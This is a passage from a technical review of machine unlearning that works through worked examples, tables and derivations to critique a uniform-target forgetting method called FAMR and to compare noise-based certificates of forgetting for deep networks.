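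The change in curvature matters because H sums over all the training data, while H_u covers only the forget set. Without the retain set, H_u lacks the resistance that Koh and Liang describe. For any one image, though, the two losses have the same second derivatives with respect to the logits, since changing the target only adds a linear term.

The one-weight example shows that these quantities can differ greatly. When the retain-set loss has curvature 0.1, the retrained weight is 3.82. With λ also set to 0.1, Equation 8 predicts that FAMR will raise the weight from 4 to 4.08, but FAMR's actual optimum is 1.24.

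With its sign corrected, equation 8 approximates the solution of a sensible problem. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that adding λ to the curvature corresponds to minimising the loss without the removed data plus (λ/2)||θ − θ0||². This objective combines FAMR's anchor with ordinary training on the retain set. In the one-weight example, minimising it gives a weight of 3.91 for λ = 0.1, and the solution approaches the retrained weight as λ falls to zero.

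### Where each method pushes hardest

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of that class. Removal ascends this gradient, so it lowers the logit in proportion to 1 − p. FAMR descends the uniform-target gradient, which lowers the logit in proportion to p − 0.1 when there are ten classes.

| Probability of the correct class | Push from removal | Push from the uniform target |
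|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The uniform target pushes the correct class's logit down hardest on images the network classifies confidently, which is where removal pushes it down least. A well-trained network is confident about most of its training images, so most of a typical forget set belongs near the top of the table. If the correct class's probability is below 0.1, the uniform target raises its logit, while removal still lowers it.

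Removal and the uniform target also treat the wrong classes differently. Suppose an image has 0.99 on "cat", 0.008 on "dog" and 0.00025 on each of the other eight classes. Removal raises the dog logit in proportion to 0.008 and each of the others in proportion to 0.00025, so the most plausible alternative rises far more than the rest. The uniform target raises the dog logit by 0.092 and each of the others by almost 0.1, so the implausible classes rise slightly more. A retrained network behaves more like removal, for example when it mistakes automobiles for trucks.

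Warnecke and colleagues' update for changing labels uses the gradient with the new label minus the gradient with the old one. If the new label is the uniform distribution, this difference is 0.9 for the correct class whatever the model predicts, which is why the two pushes add up to 0.9 in every row of the table. For an image the model classifies confidently, FAMR provides nearly all of that push. FAMR is therefore closer to an attempt at retraining with uniform labels on the forgotten images than to retraining without them, although it still lacks the retain set's curvature.

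These figures describe pushes at the logits, not the final change in the model. The inverse Hessian can turn a small push into a large change in the weights if the retain-set loss has low curvature. In the one-weight example, removal starts from a push of 0.018 and lowers the correct class's probability from 0.982 to 0.979 when the curvature is 0.1, but to 0.90 when it is 0.01.

### Equation 9 and the Hessian

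Sanga and colleagues next subtract equation 7 from equation 8 to bound the distance between FAMR's solution and the retrained model. With g for Σ∇ℓ(θ0), the subtraction gives

θ* − w* = λ H⁻¹ (H + λI)⁻¹ g

If μ, the smallest eigenvalue of H, is positive, it follows that

||θ* − w*|| ≤ (λ/μ²) ||g||

The algebra is correct and would be the same if both equations had a plus sign, so the sign error does no harm here. But the substitution in equation 8 is a problem, because the bound compares a removal step that includes λ with one that does not, and neither of them is FAMR.

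It also requires μ to be positive. Adding the same number to every bias in a classifier's last layer changes no prediction, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The cross-entropy therefore has no curvature in that direction, so μ cannot be positive unless training also penalised large weights. Sanga and colleagues mention only standard cross-entropy.

That direction is harmless, since g has no component along it and the bound could use the smallest nonzero eigenvalue instead. But deep networks usually have many eigenvalues close to zero. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports several in a small overparameterised network, too many to invert H directly. With an eigenvalue μ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, λ/μ² is ten million.

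Negative eigenvalues cause a different problem. The formula squares μ, so it doesn't distinguish negative values from positive ones. If μ = −0.1 and λ = 0.1, it gives a modest factor of 10, but H + λI has no inverse and equation 8 has no unique solution. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that training typically stops at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary, where H is singular or indefinite. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that when H is singular, there may not even be a unique answer to how the weights would respond to removing data.

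### What happens as λ falls to zero

Sanga and colleagues conclude that θ* approaches w* as λ approaches zero. But for the objective FAMR actually minimises, one can show that the predictions on the forget set become uniform in this limit.

Suppose some weights θ_u give exactly uniform predictions on the forget set. Their forgetting loss is zero, so their objective is just the anchor term. A minimiser θ* cannot do worse:

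L_forget(θ*) + (λ/2)||θ* − θ0||² ≤ (λ/2)||θ_u − θ0||²

As λ goes to zero, so does the right side, and therefore the forgetting loss. Dividing by λ/2 also shows that θ* is never further from θ0 than θ_u is. As λ falls, FAMR's solution therefore approaches the weights nearest to θ0 that give uniform outputs on the forget set.

Any ordinary classifier can produce uniform outputs, because setting the last layer's weights and biases to zero makes every logit equal. If those weights and biases originally have a combined L2 norm of 10, then with λ = 0.0001 the forgetting loss at FAMR's solution, summed over the forget set, is at most 0.005. That solution can approach the retrained weights w* only if the retrained model also gives uniform outputs on the forget set.

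The one-weight example has two possible retrained weights, one for each retain-set loss:

| λ | FAMR's weight | Distance to w* = 3.82 | Distance to w* = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 2.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 3.82 | 2.20 |

In both cases, FAMR's weight passes the retrained weight as λ falls and then keeps moving away from it, whereas under equation 9 the distance should shrink to zero. The two weights match at a λ of about 2.7 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, but finding these values requires knowing the retrained weight. With millions of weights, there may be no λ that matches them all.

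The published experiments provide little evidence about this limit. Bae and colleagues note that, for quadratic losses, stopping early has much the same effect as penalizing distance from the starting point. FAMR's runs were short, so its networks may have behaved as if λ were well above 0.1.

### The output bound

Equation 10 turns a distance between weights into a distance between outputs:

||f_θ*(x) − f_w*(x)|| ≤ L_f ||θ* − w*||

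The Lipschitz constant L_f limits how fast the outputs can change. If such a constant exists, the inequality is true by definition. Sanga and colleagues call the inequality "an approximate certificate of removal fidelity".

The Lipschitz constant here has to describe how the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, which is harder to limit than the usual response to changes in the input. In the earlier two-layer example, where the logit is the product ab, the logit changes at a rate of up to √(a² + b²). That is 2.8 at a = b = 2 and 28 at a = b = 20, so no single constant covers all weights. One could find a constant for a limited region around θ0 and w*, but that requires knowing roughly where w* is. In a network with many layers, a constant that holds throughout the region could also be far larger than the typical rate of change. Sanga and colleagues do not give a value for the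 constant for any of their networks.

Even if the constant were good, the distance it multiplies would still be unknown. Equation 9 was meant to supply that distance, but it describes a different solution. The bound on drift shows that λ limits how far the outputs move from those of the original model. To work out from this how close FAMR is to the retrained model, we would also need to know how far the retrained model is from the original.

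### How good is the correct step in a deep network?

A corrected version of the argument would still depend on influence functions predicting the effect of retraining, and the evidence that they do so in deep networks is mixed.

Koh and Liang had encouraging results with a convolutional network of 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They retrained by continuing from the trained weights, which suits a method that predicts local changes.

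Bae and colleagues ran a harder test. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retrained from the original starting point. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The same predictions had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the solution of a different problem, whose objective has three parts:

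- a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data
- a reward for increasing the loss on the removed example
- an anchor to the trained weights

They conclude that influence functions are accurate for this question rather than the one about retraining. FAMR shares the anchor but does not penalize changes to predictions on other data.

Removing more data makes the estimate worse. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the model's response to removal as linear rises sharply with the share of examples removed, and FAMR's experiments remove a whole class at once. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that in high-dimensional settings, accurate predictions require at least two Newton steps, even when only one example is removed.

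In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of digits and found that more faithful approximations of the curvature matrix H consistently gave better influence estimates. FAMR leaves out the retain set's contribution to H entirely.

### Measuring the gap in outputs

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) contains the most detailed recent analysis of how far unlearned models end up from retrained ones. It covers several gradient-based methods but not FAMR or any other uniform-target objective.

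One experiment used small networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, which then had to forget 200 random images. Each of six methods was tuned so that its cross-entropy on the forget set was within 10% of the retrained model's. The methods averaged between 0.171 and 0.178, compared with 0.173 for retraining. But their accuracy on the forgotten images ranged from 90.4% to 97.2%, compared with 94.0% for the retrained model. Their KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions also varied by a factor of two. A simple membership test performed close to chance for all six.

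The differences were larger when the networks forgot a whole digit. Four methods reached almost the same cross-entropy on that digit, between 4.37 and 4.40, with zero accuracy, but their typical logit gap from the retrained model ranged from 0.009 to 0.509. The method with the smallest gap had an advantage because its forgetting term was almost inactive. What remained was ordinary training on the retain set, with the same optimiser and number of steps that produced the reference model, so the small gap mainly shows how well training on retained data works.

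The Newton step, which is the correct removal step, had the largest gap on the forgotten digit, at 0.728. The network had only 24 hidden units, so the approximation that Sanga and colleagues rely on can fail in models much smaller than a Vision Transformer.

To explain such gaps, Zhao and colleagues derive an exact formula for linear regression. They start with GradDiff, a method that minimises the retain-set loss minus ρ times the forget-set loss. Its gap from the retrained model on any set of inputs a is

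(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e_f

Here n is the number of training examples and e_f lists the retrained model's errors on the forget set. The K matrices measure leverage, which is how strongly a change aimed at one example affects the output on another, given the resistance of the retained data. Two of them matter most:

- *Forget self-leverage*, K_ff, measures how distinctive the forgotten examples are. It is high for an example unlike anything in the retain set, and it amplifies the errors.
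- *Retain cross-leverage*, K_rf, takes the place of K_af when the inputs are the retained examples. It measures how much of the change spills over onto them.

We can check this with the three numbers from earlier. Retraining without the 9 gives 1.5, which is an error of −7.5 on the 9. Each leverage divided by n is 0.5, so for ρ = 0.5 the gap is 0.25 × (−7.5)/(1 − 0.25) = −2.5. GradDiff therefore ends at −1, well past the retrained value. At ρ = 2 the denominator is zero and the objective no longer has a unique minimum.

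Self-leverage also explains how a confidently fitted example can matter a lot. In a linear model, removing one example and retraining multiplies the error on that example by 1 + K_ff/n. If K_ff/n is 50, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.51.

FAMR would need its own formula. Two of the methods that Zhao and colleagues analyse, plain gradient ascent and a weighted version of it, also lack a retain-set loss, and their gaps are about as large as the retrained model's outputs. But the penalty in those methods pulls the weights toward zero, while FAMR's anchor pulls them toward θ0, which is probably a much better reference point.

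For nonlinear networks, the formula is only a local approximation. When Zhao and colleagues started the search for each solution at the retrained model, the formula predicted the pattern of gaps on forgotten images well, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. In a check that started from the original model, as real unlearning does, GradDiff reached a different solution and the correlation was about zero.

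Zhao and colleagues also tested whether leverage scores for language models, computed from the original model before any unlearning, could predict which retained examples unlearning would disturb most. The rank correlations were moderate, from 0.26 to 0.49. The scores did not clearly improve on simpler ones, such as the size of each example's gradient, and they could not predict how large the gap from retraining would be.

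## What would a certificate of forgetting require?

For deep networks, most certificates combine two things: an upper bound Δ on the distance from the unlearned weights to the retrained weights w*, and enough random noise to hide a gap of that size. Zhang and colleagues state the rule that connects them. If an unlearning step produces weights w with ||w − w*|| ≤ Δ, adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning, provided that the noise has a standard deviation of

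σ ≥ (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

In this comparison, the retrained model gets the same noise as the unlearned one, so there are two distributions of possible models, one centred on w and the other on w*. An inspector who receives a single model has to guess which distribution it came from, and only its position along the line through the two centres helps. The centres are at most Δ apart, so if σ is several times Δ, the distributions overlap almost completely.

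If Δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84, so σ has to be about 0.048. (A tighter formula that Zhang and colleagues also cite lowers this to about 0.037.) Reducing ε to 0.1 would multiply σ by ten.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.048 is added to every weight. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 48, almost 5,000 times the gap it hides. Whether the network still works depends on how sensitive its outputs are to random changes in the weights. It also depends on Δ, which someone has to bound without retraining the model.

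### Bounding the distance in a deep network

Zhang and colleagues start from the Newton step on the retain-set loss F, with a damping constant a added to the curvature:

w = θ0 − (H + aI)⁻¹ ∇F(θ0)

Here H is the Hessian of F at θ0. They also keep the weights within a ball of radius R during training, for both the original and the retrained model. Their bound follows in four steps:

1. If the curvature of F were constant, an undamped Newton step would land exactly on w*. If the second derivatives vary at a rate of at most M, the resulting error in the gradient is at most (M/2)||θ0 − w*||².
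2. The damping adds an error of at most a||θ0 − w*||.
3. The inverse matrix multiplies both errors by at most 1/(a + μ), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H.
4. Both models lie in the ball, so ||θ0 − w*|| is at most 2R.

Together these give

||w − w*|| ≤ 2R(MR + a)/(a + μ)

The loss does not have to be convex. A faster version estimates the inverse matrix from samples of retained data. It runs over ten times faster than retraining but adds terms to the bound.

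Zhang and colleagues compared the bound with the actual distance to a retrained network. They used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with R = 20 and 1,000 random images to forget.

| Damping a | Bound on the distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.2 |

However, two points in a ball of radius 20 are never more than 40 apart. The original network therefore has a bound of 40 with no unlearning, which is lower than every bound in the table. The formula gives at least 2R whenever MR is at least μ, and Zhang and colleagues set M = 1 and μ = 0, which meets this condition for any R. More damping lowers the bound by making the Newton step smaller, but the measured distance barely changes, which suggests that the original network was also about 26 away from the retrained one.

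The bounds in the table may be too low. A footnote corrects the formula for the faster version, but the table appears to use the earlier formula. With the same constants, the corrected formula would give bounds above 600 for every value of a.

With Δ = 44, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would need a σ of about 212. For this network, Zhang and colleagues used 0.001. They first chose a noise level that preserved accuracy, then calculated the guarantee it supported. Across their experiments, they report ε from 100 to 5,000 and δ from 0.1 to 1. At ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows an inspector to be almost perfectly accurate, and at δ = 1 any procedure satisfies the definition.

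They also acknowledge that M and a similar constant for the gradients are intractable to bound in practice, so they set both by hand. The stated values of ε are therefore imprecise as well as large. After unlearning, the CIFAR-10 network scored 87.8% on the forgotten images. The original scored 88.0% and the retrained network 82.7%, so unlearning had hardly changed the network. The theorem is useful because it identifies what a certificate for a deep network would need to measure, but these experiments do not provide a strong certificate.

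### Trying the same route on FAMR

Sanga and colleagues add no noise, but someone could add it afterwards if there were a bound on the distance from FAMR's solution θ* to w*. The obvious way to get one uses the triangle inequality. (The derivation below is original and does not come from a published paper.)

||θ* − w*|| ≤ ||θ* − θ0|| + ||θ0 − w*||

The first term on the right is the drift, which the anchor limits. The second is the distance between the original and retrained models, which FAMR does not affect. The total is therefore smallest when the drift is zero, which happens when FAMR leaves the original model unchanged.

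For any given ε and δ, the noise σ required for certification is proportional to the bound, which is ||θ0 − w*|| for the original model and that distance plus the drift for FAMR's model. With this method, a company would get a better guarantee by adding noise to the original model and skipping FAMR.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example with 500 images and λ = 0.1, the anchor allowed a drift of up to 195. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that drift alone adds about 950 to σ. A larger λ would reduce this addition, but only by making FAMR change the model less.

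The one-weight example shows what the triangle inequality misses. The table gives the σ needed for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 at each of the two possible retrained weights, with λ = 0.1.

| | w* = 3.82 | w* = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, from its actual distance | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| FAMR, from the triangle inequality | 14.2 | 22.1 |
| FAMR, from its actual distance | 12.5 | 4.7 |

In the second case, FAMR ends up closer to the retrained weight than the original model was, and about half as much noise would be enough. The derivation shows only that a limit on drift cannot establish that FAMR has moved closer. To establish that, one needs to know the direction of w* from θ0, which depends on the retain set.

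### Can any method certify forgetting from the forget set alone?

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that methods which, like FAMR, receive only the trained model and the data to forget cannot in general combine a small ε with useful accuracy. This suggests that a better bound would not solve the problem in general.

The proof uses several datasets that produce nearly the same original model but clearly different retrained models after the same forget set is removed. The two retain-set losses in the one-weight example have this property, and a method given only the weight and the forget set has to treat them identically.

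A simplified version of the argument, with δ = 0, shows how this limits ε:

1. Suppose N datasets give the same original model, but their retrained models fall in N regions that do not overlap.
2. The unlearning method has the same distribution of outputs in all N cases.
3. To satisfy the guarantee in each case, it must put a probability of at least e^(−ε) on each region.
4. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so N e^(−ε) ≤ 1 and ε is at least ln N.

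With a thousand such datasets, ε would be at least 6.9. Adding enough noise to the retrained models would make the regions overlap and remove this limit, but it would also reduce accuracy.

The theorem does not hold if the trained model stores a copy of its training data, because an unlearning method can then extract the retain set from the weights and retrain on it. The limit therefore depends on the training procedure, and applying it to FAMR's Vision Transformers would require showing that many different retain sets lead to almost the same network. FAMR could not benefit from the exception, however, because it does not extract retained data from the weights.

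### Noisy fine-tuning on retained data

With retained data available, there is a way to certify deep networks without knowing how curved their loss is. *SoK* describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical approach for non-convex losses. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the loss. Their main method works like this:

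1. Scale down the original weights, if necessary, so that their length is at most R₀.
2. Compute the gradient g on a batch of retained data, and scale it down to a length of at most R₁.
3. Replace the weights x with x − γ(g + λx) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, where γ is the learning rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T updates, then fine-tune normally on the retain set.

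The term λx shrinks the weights toward zero. Without it, the theorem gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning for

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (R₀ + R₁γT)² / (ε²T)

With it, and with γλ between ½ and 1, the theorem requires

σ² = 72γλ ln(1/δ) (R₀(1 − γλ)^T + R₁/λ)² / ε²

The proof compares two runs of the procedure, one from the original model and one from the retrained model. Neither run uses the forget set, so they differ only in their starting points. Each update multiplies the distance between the runs by 1 − γλ and then adds at most 2γR₁, because the two scaled gradients may point in opposite directions. The noise gradually hides the remaining difference.

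Suppose R₀ = R₁ = 1, γ = 0.01, λ = 0, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Adding all the noise at once requires σ = 9.7, whereas 100 noisy updates require σ of about 2.0 each. Their total noise is larger, about 20, but training can repair some of the damage between updates.

Shrinking the weights reduces the noise needed far more. In one CIFAR-10 setting, Koloskova and colleagues used R₀ = 20 and γλ = 0.5, so each update halved the weights before adding the gradient and the noise. After 11 updates, this halving had shrunk the original weights to 1/2,048 of their size. A σ of 0.26 was enough for ε = 1, compared with 194 for adding the noise all at once.

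They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, removing a random 10% of the training data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many epochs each approach took to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise all at once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test. Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and trained and unlearned only a small network on top. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole model only if the pretraining data did not contain the forget set. That condition would probably fail for FAMR's ImageNet-100 networks, whose pretraining data included the forgotten class.

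### Does the certified model keep anything useful?

Koloskova and colleagues attribute the savings to useful information that survives from the original model. An argument by Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, makes this doubtful. The guarantee holds for any two starting points, because the first step scales down whatever weights it receives. One of those starting points could be a randomly initialised network. The guarantee then implies

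Pr[failure from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[failure from the original weights] + 2δ

where failure means ending below some chosen accuracy. With ε = 1, if the procedure fails 1% of the time from the original model, it fails at most about 2.7% of the time from random weights. So the certified procedure cannot both guarantee good accuracy and be much faster than training from scratch. If it were, running it from random weights would itself be a faster way to train.

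The published settings are consistent with this. In the CIFAR-10 run with a budget of 10 epochs, the first step reduced the norm of the original weights to at most 0.1. Each of the ten updates then added a noise vector with a norm of about 12, so probably little of the original network survived. The savings may instead come from the scale of the noisy starting weights, or from choosing the noise settings separately for each budget.

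Dolgova and Stich also applied noisy fine-tuning to a larger network, ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-10. ViT-Tiny is the smallest architecture in FAMR's experiments. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They prove a minimum noise level for each update, but it applies only to this method of proof, and a different analysis might need less noise.

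They propose two changes. The first divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. This leaves σ unchanged but disturbs fewer weights at each step. The second replaces the worst-case radius R₀ with half of a high-probability bound on ||θ0 − w*||, the actual distance between the original and retrained models. The certificate then no longer has to cover random starting weights, so the argument about speed does not apply. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the block-wise method lost much less accuracy than standard noisy fine-tuning under the same distance bound.

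But the guarantee now depends on a distance that is hard to know without retraining. Dolgova and Stich estimate this distance in their experiments and say the certificate is conditional on the estimate. Certifying FAMR through the triangle inequality would require the same distance.

A company could also prepare for deletion requests by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the distribution of trained models. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model satisfies the definition of certified unlearning without changes to its weights. But the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. To get ε = 1 for 500 images, training would need ε = 0.002 for each image. In the CIFAR-100 test by Koloskova and colleagues, a network trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with a much looser guarantee of ε = 50.

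Applying FAMR to a model trained with differential privacy could weaken its certificate. The original model would depend only weakly on the forget set, but FAMR uses that set directly in every update, and the resulting uniform predictions could reveal which examples were in it.

### Why an anchor preserves the difference

Noisy fine-tuning and FAMR both include a squared penalty on the weights, and the two penalties differ only in where they pull. One pulls toward zero, which is the same point whatever the training data was. The other pulls toward θ0, which training produced partly from the forget set. This turns out to matter a great deal for certification. (The following derivation is also original.)

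Take the two runs from the proof by Koloskova and colleagues, and replace the pull toward zero with an anchor. The run that starts at the original model has its anchor at θ0. The comparison run has no access to the forget set, so it cannot use θ0, and its anchor is its own starting point, w*. Leaving out the gradients, and using the same noise in both runs so that it cancels in the difference, the updates are

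x(t+1) = x(t) − γλ(x(t) − θ0)

y(t+1) = y(t) − γλ(y(t) − w*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

x(t+1) − y(t+1) = (1 − γλ)(x(t) − y(t)) + γλ(θ0 − w*)

If d(t) is the distance between the runs, then

d(t+1) ≤ (1 − γλ) d(t) + γλ ||θ0 − w*||

The first term is the same shrinkage as before, and the second restores part of the original difference at every step. Since the runs start exactly ||θ0 − w*|| apart, the two effects cancel and the distance never falls. The table shows this for γλ = 0.5 and a starting distance of 1. In the last column, the two runs start at the same point but keep their separate anchors.

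| Updates | Pull toward zero | Anchors at θ0 and w* | Same start, separate anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |

Even if something completely erased the difference between the two models, the anchors would restore nearly all of it within five updates. Stronger anchors would restore it faster.

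Gradients from retained data can counteract this. If the retain-set loss is quadratic with curvature h in some direction, the difference between the two runs settles at a fraction λ/(h + λ) of its original size. With h = λ = 0.1, half of it remains. An anchored method with retained data could therefore remove much of the forget set's influence in directions where h is large relative to λ, but very little where h is small. FAMR uses no gradients from retained data, and its forgetting loss acts only on the run that has data to forget, so nothing reduces the difference between the runs.

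The problem is the anchor's position, which a company could change. FAMR's CIFAR-100 networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the pretrained weights do not depend on which CIFAR-100 images the company later has to forget. If both runs used those weights as the anchor, the second term would vanish and the difference would shrink as it does with a pull toward zero. But the pull toward the pretrained weights would also undo the fine-tuning that taught the network its current task, so the company would need retained data to restore it.

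### Certifying without the original data

Basaran and colleagues show what a certificate can look like for a company that no longer has its training data. They replace the missing data with a surrogate dataset, such as public images of a similar kind, and proceed in three steps:

1. Estimate the Hessian of the retain set by computing the Hessian on the surrogate data and subtracting the forget set's share.
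2. Take a Newton step. The gradient it needs is available from the forget set alone, because at the original optimum the forget-set and retain-set gradients cancel.
3. Add Gaussian noise by the same formula as before, with a Δ that accounts for the mismatch between the surrogate and the original data.

The mismatch enters as the total variation distance, written TV, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the original and surrogate datasets both have n examples and the forget set has m, the bound is

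Δ = 2κLm²/(α³n²) + ||g|| · 2mnβ·TV/(nα − mβ)²

Here g is the average gradient on the forget set, L bounds the size of the gradients, and κ bounds how quickly the second derivatives vary. The curvature of the loss lies between α and β. The first term is the error of the Newton step. The second is proportional to the mismatch TV, so doubling TV doubles the noise needed to cover that term.

The theorem requires α to be positive, which rules out ordinary deep networks. The forget set must also make up less than α/β of the data. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in some directions than in others, the certificate can only cover removing less than 1% of the data.

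Nobody can measure TV without the original data. Basaran and colleagues instead estimate the KL divergence and convert it into an upper limit on TV. To get the estimate, they train a second classifier on the surrogate data, compare its predictions with those of the original classifier, and use the original classifier to generate artificial inputs. The conversion is cautious, so a KL divergence of 0.1 gives a TV limit of 0.31. They acknowledge that the exact guarantee requires the true distance and that using an estimate weakens it. They also tune the other constants for each experiment.

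The results were close to those of the same method with access to the original data. One test removed a whole CIFAR-10 class from a network simplified to make its loss convex. Accuracy was 93.5% on the retained data and 5.1% on the forgotten class, compared with 93.2% and 4.2% with the original data.

This work doesn't contradict the theorem about forget-only methods, because the surrogate data supplies information about the retain set that those methods lack. FAMR has no such data, so it has no mismatch to measure and cannot calculate how much noise it needs.

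Conversely, full access to the retain set can reduce the noise needed. Differential privacy has to hide changes to any possible dataset, while an unlearning certificate only requires a comparison with retraining on the data that remains. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that noise based on this narrower comparison is sufficient and, in some cases, necessary. Applied to two existing methods, the approach replaces a worst-case assumption about curvature with bounds that depend on the data. The models needed less noise and were more accurate under the same certificate.

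### When the forget set is unrepresentative

Deletion requests are rarely a random sample. They may come mostly from one country after a change in the law, or concern one sensitive topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that certificates based on a Newton step become much less efficient in such cases.

The error of a Newton step grows with the square of ||θ0 − w*||, the distance to the retrained model. Removing an unrepresentative forget set changes the balance of the remaining data and can move the retrained model further away. Guo and Cao add that the limits on how quickly the gradient and curvature can change also become looser, which increases the noise.

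They propose taking several Newton steps instead of one, and keeping each one short enough to stay where the quadratic approximation is reliable. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with deliberately biased forget sets. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each method and for its own retrained model.

| Method | Retrained (%) | Unlearned (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one step | 78.4 | 69.2 | 9.3 |
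| Guo and Cao, several limited steps | 76.8 | 73.6 | 3.2 |

The gap for the one-step method also widened as the forget set became more biased. The comparison is slightly uneven because the retrained models differ by 1.6 points. The new method still assumes that damping makes the loss bend upward everywhere the steps go, and that someone can estimate how quickly the gradient changes there.

A gap in accuracy measures how much accuracy is lost to certification, and the guarantee can still hold if the bound on Δ holds. But if its noise was set for random deletions, the certificate might not cover a biased forget set, because the retrained model could be farther away than assumed. FAMR's experiments remove an entire class, so the forget set is very far from a random sample of the training data.

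## Can uniform predictions be certified instead?

Certifying forgetting requires comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, which usually doesn't exist. But anyone who has the network and the images to forget can measure how close to uniform its predictions on those images are, without a retrained model.

The check is to run the network on every image in the forget set and report the largest gap between any predicted probability and 1/C. If the gap is 0.05 for a ten-class network, no image in the set gets a probability above 0.15 for any class. The result is exact for those images, requires no assumptions about the loss, and takes one pass through the set.

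If a company reports only its forgetting loss, Pinsker's inequality gives a similar guarantee:

|p_k − 1/C| ≤ √(KL/2), for every class k

The inequality holds for either direction of the KL divergence. For example, a ten-class prediction with 0.2 on one class and the rest shared equally has KL(u ‖ p) = 0.037. The inequality allows a deviation from uniform of up to 0.14 for any class, and the actual maximum is 0.1. FAMR's loss is a sum over the forget set, so no image can contribute more than the total. A total of 0.02 would guarantee that every probability for every image is within 0.1 of uniform.

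The predictions of FAMR's published networks are too far from uniform for the inequality to help. Their average entropies are at most 2.63 over 100 classes, so KL(p ‖ u) averages at least 1.98. The inequality therefore allows an average deviation of 0.99, the largest possible.

Even a perfect result covers only the images on the list, not a cropped copy of one or a second photograph of the same person. The auditor also needs the images themselves, which a company that has honoured a deletion request should no longer have. And the original model would pass with a filter in front of it, so the auditor has to test the network without the filter.

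### A target other than retraining

Ashiq and colleagues designed a certificate for test-time privacy. In their example of the insurer and the mislabelled birthmark, the provider of the skin-disease model knows which images to protect but not which label would do harm. The insurer is looking for "melanoma", but a lawyer defending a doctor against a malpractice claim might want "benign".

The provider therefore can't solve the problem by lowering the probability of one label, or by training the network to give a wrong label, because with two classes the wrong label reveals the original label. With a uniform prediction, neither the insurer nor the lawyer can infer the label from the output.

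Ashiq and colleagues minimise

θ L_uniform(w) + (1 − θ) L_retain(w) + (λ/2)||w||²

In this objective, w is the network's weights and θ is a trade-off coefficient between 0 and 1, while θ0 still means the original weights. L_uniform is the sum of KL(p ‖ u) over the protected images, which reverses the direction of the KL divergence in FAMR's loss. L_retain is the sum of the cross-entropies on the retain set, so the objective protects accuracy directly. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero, not toward θ0.

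Without the penalty, a global minimum is Pareto optimal, meaning no other weights reduce one of the two losses without increasing the other. Any that did would have a lower total loss.

The simpler of their two methods fine-tunes the original network on this objective. The certified method has three steps:

1. Take a Newton step from the original weights, w = θ0 − (H + λI)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the objective and H is the Hessian of its first two terms.
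2. Calculate an upper bound Δ on the distance from w to the objective's optimum.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, using the same formula as certificates of forgetting.

The certificate states that the released model is (ε, δ)-close to the optimum of this objective, not to a retrained model.

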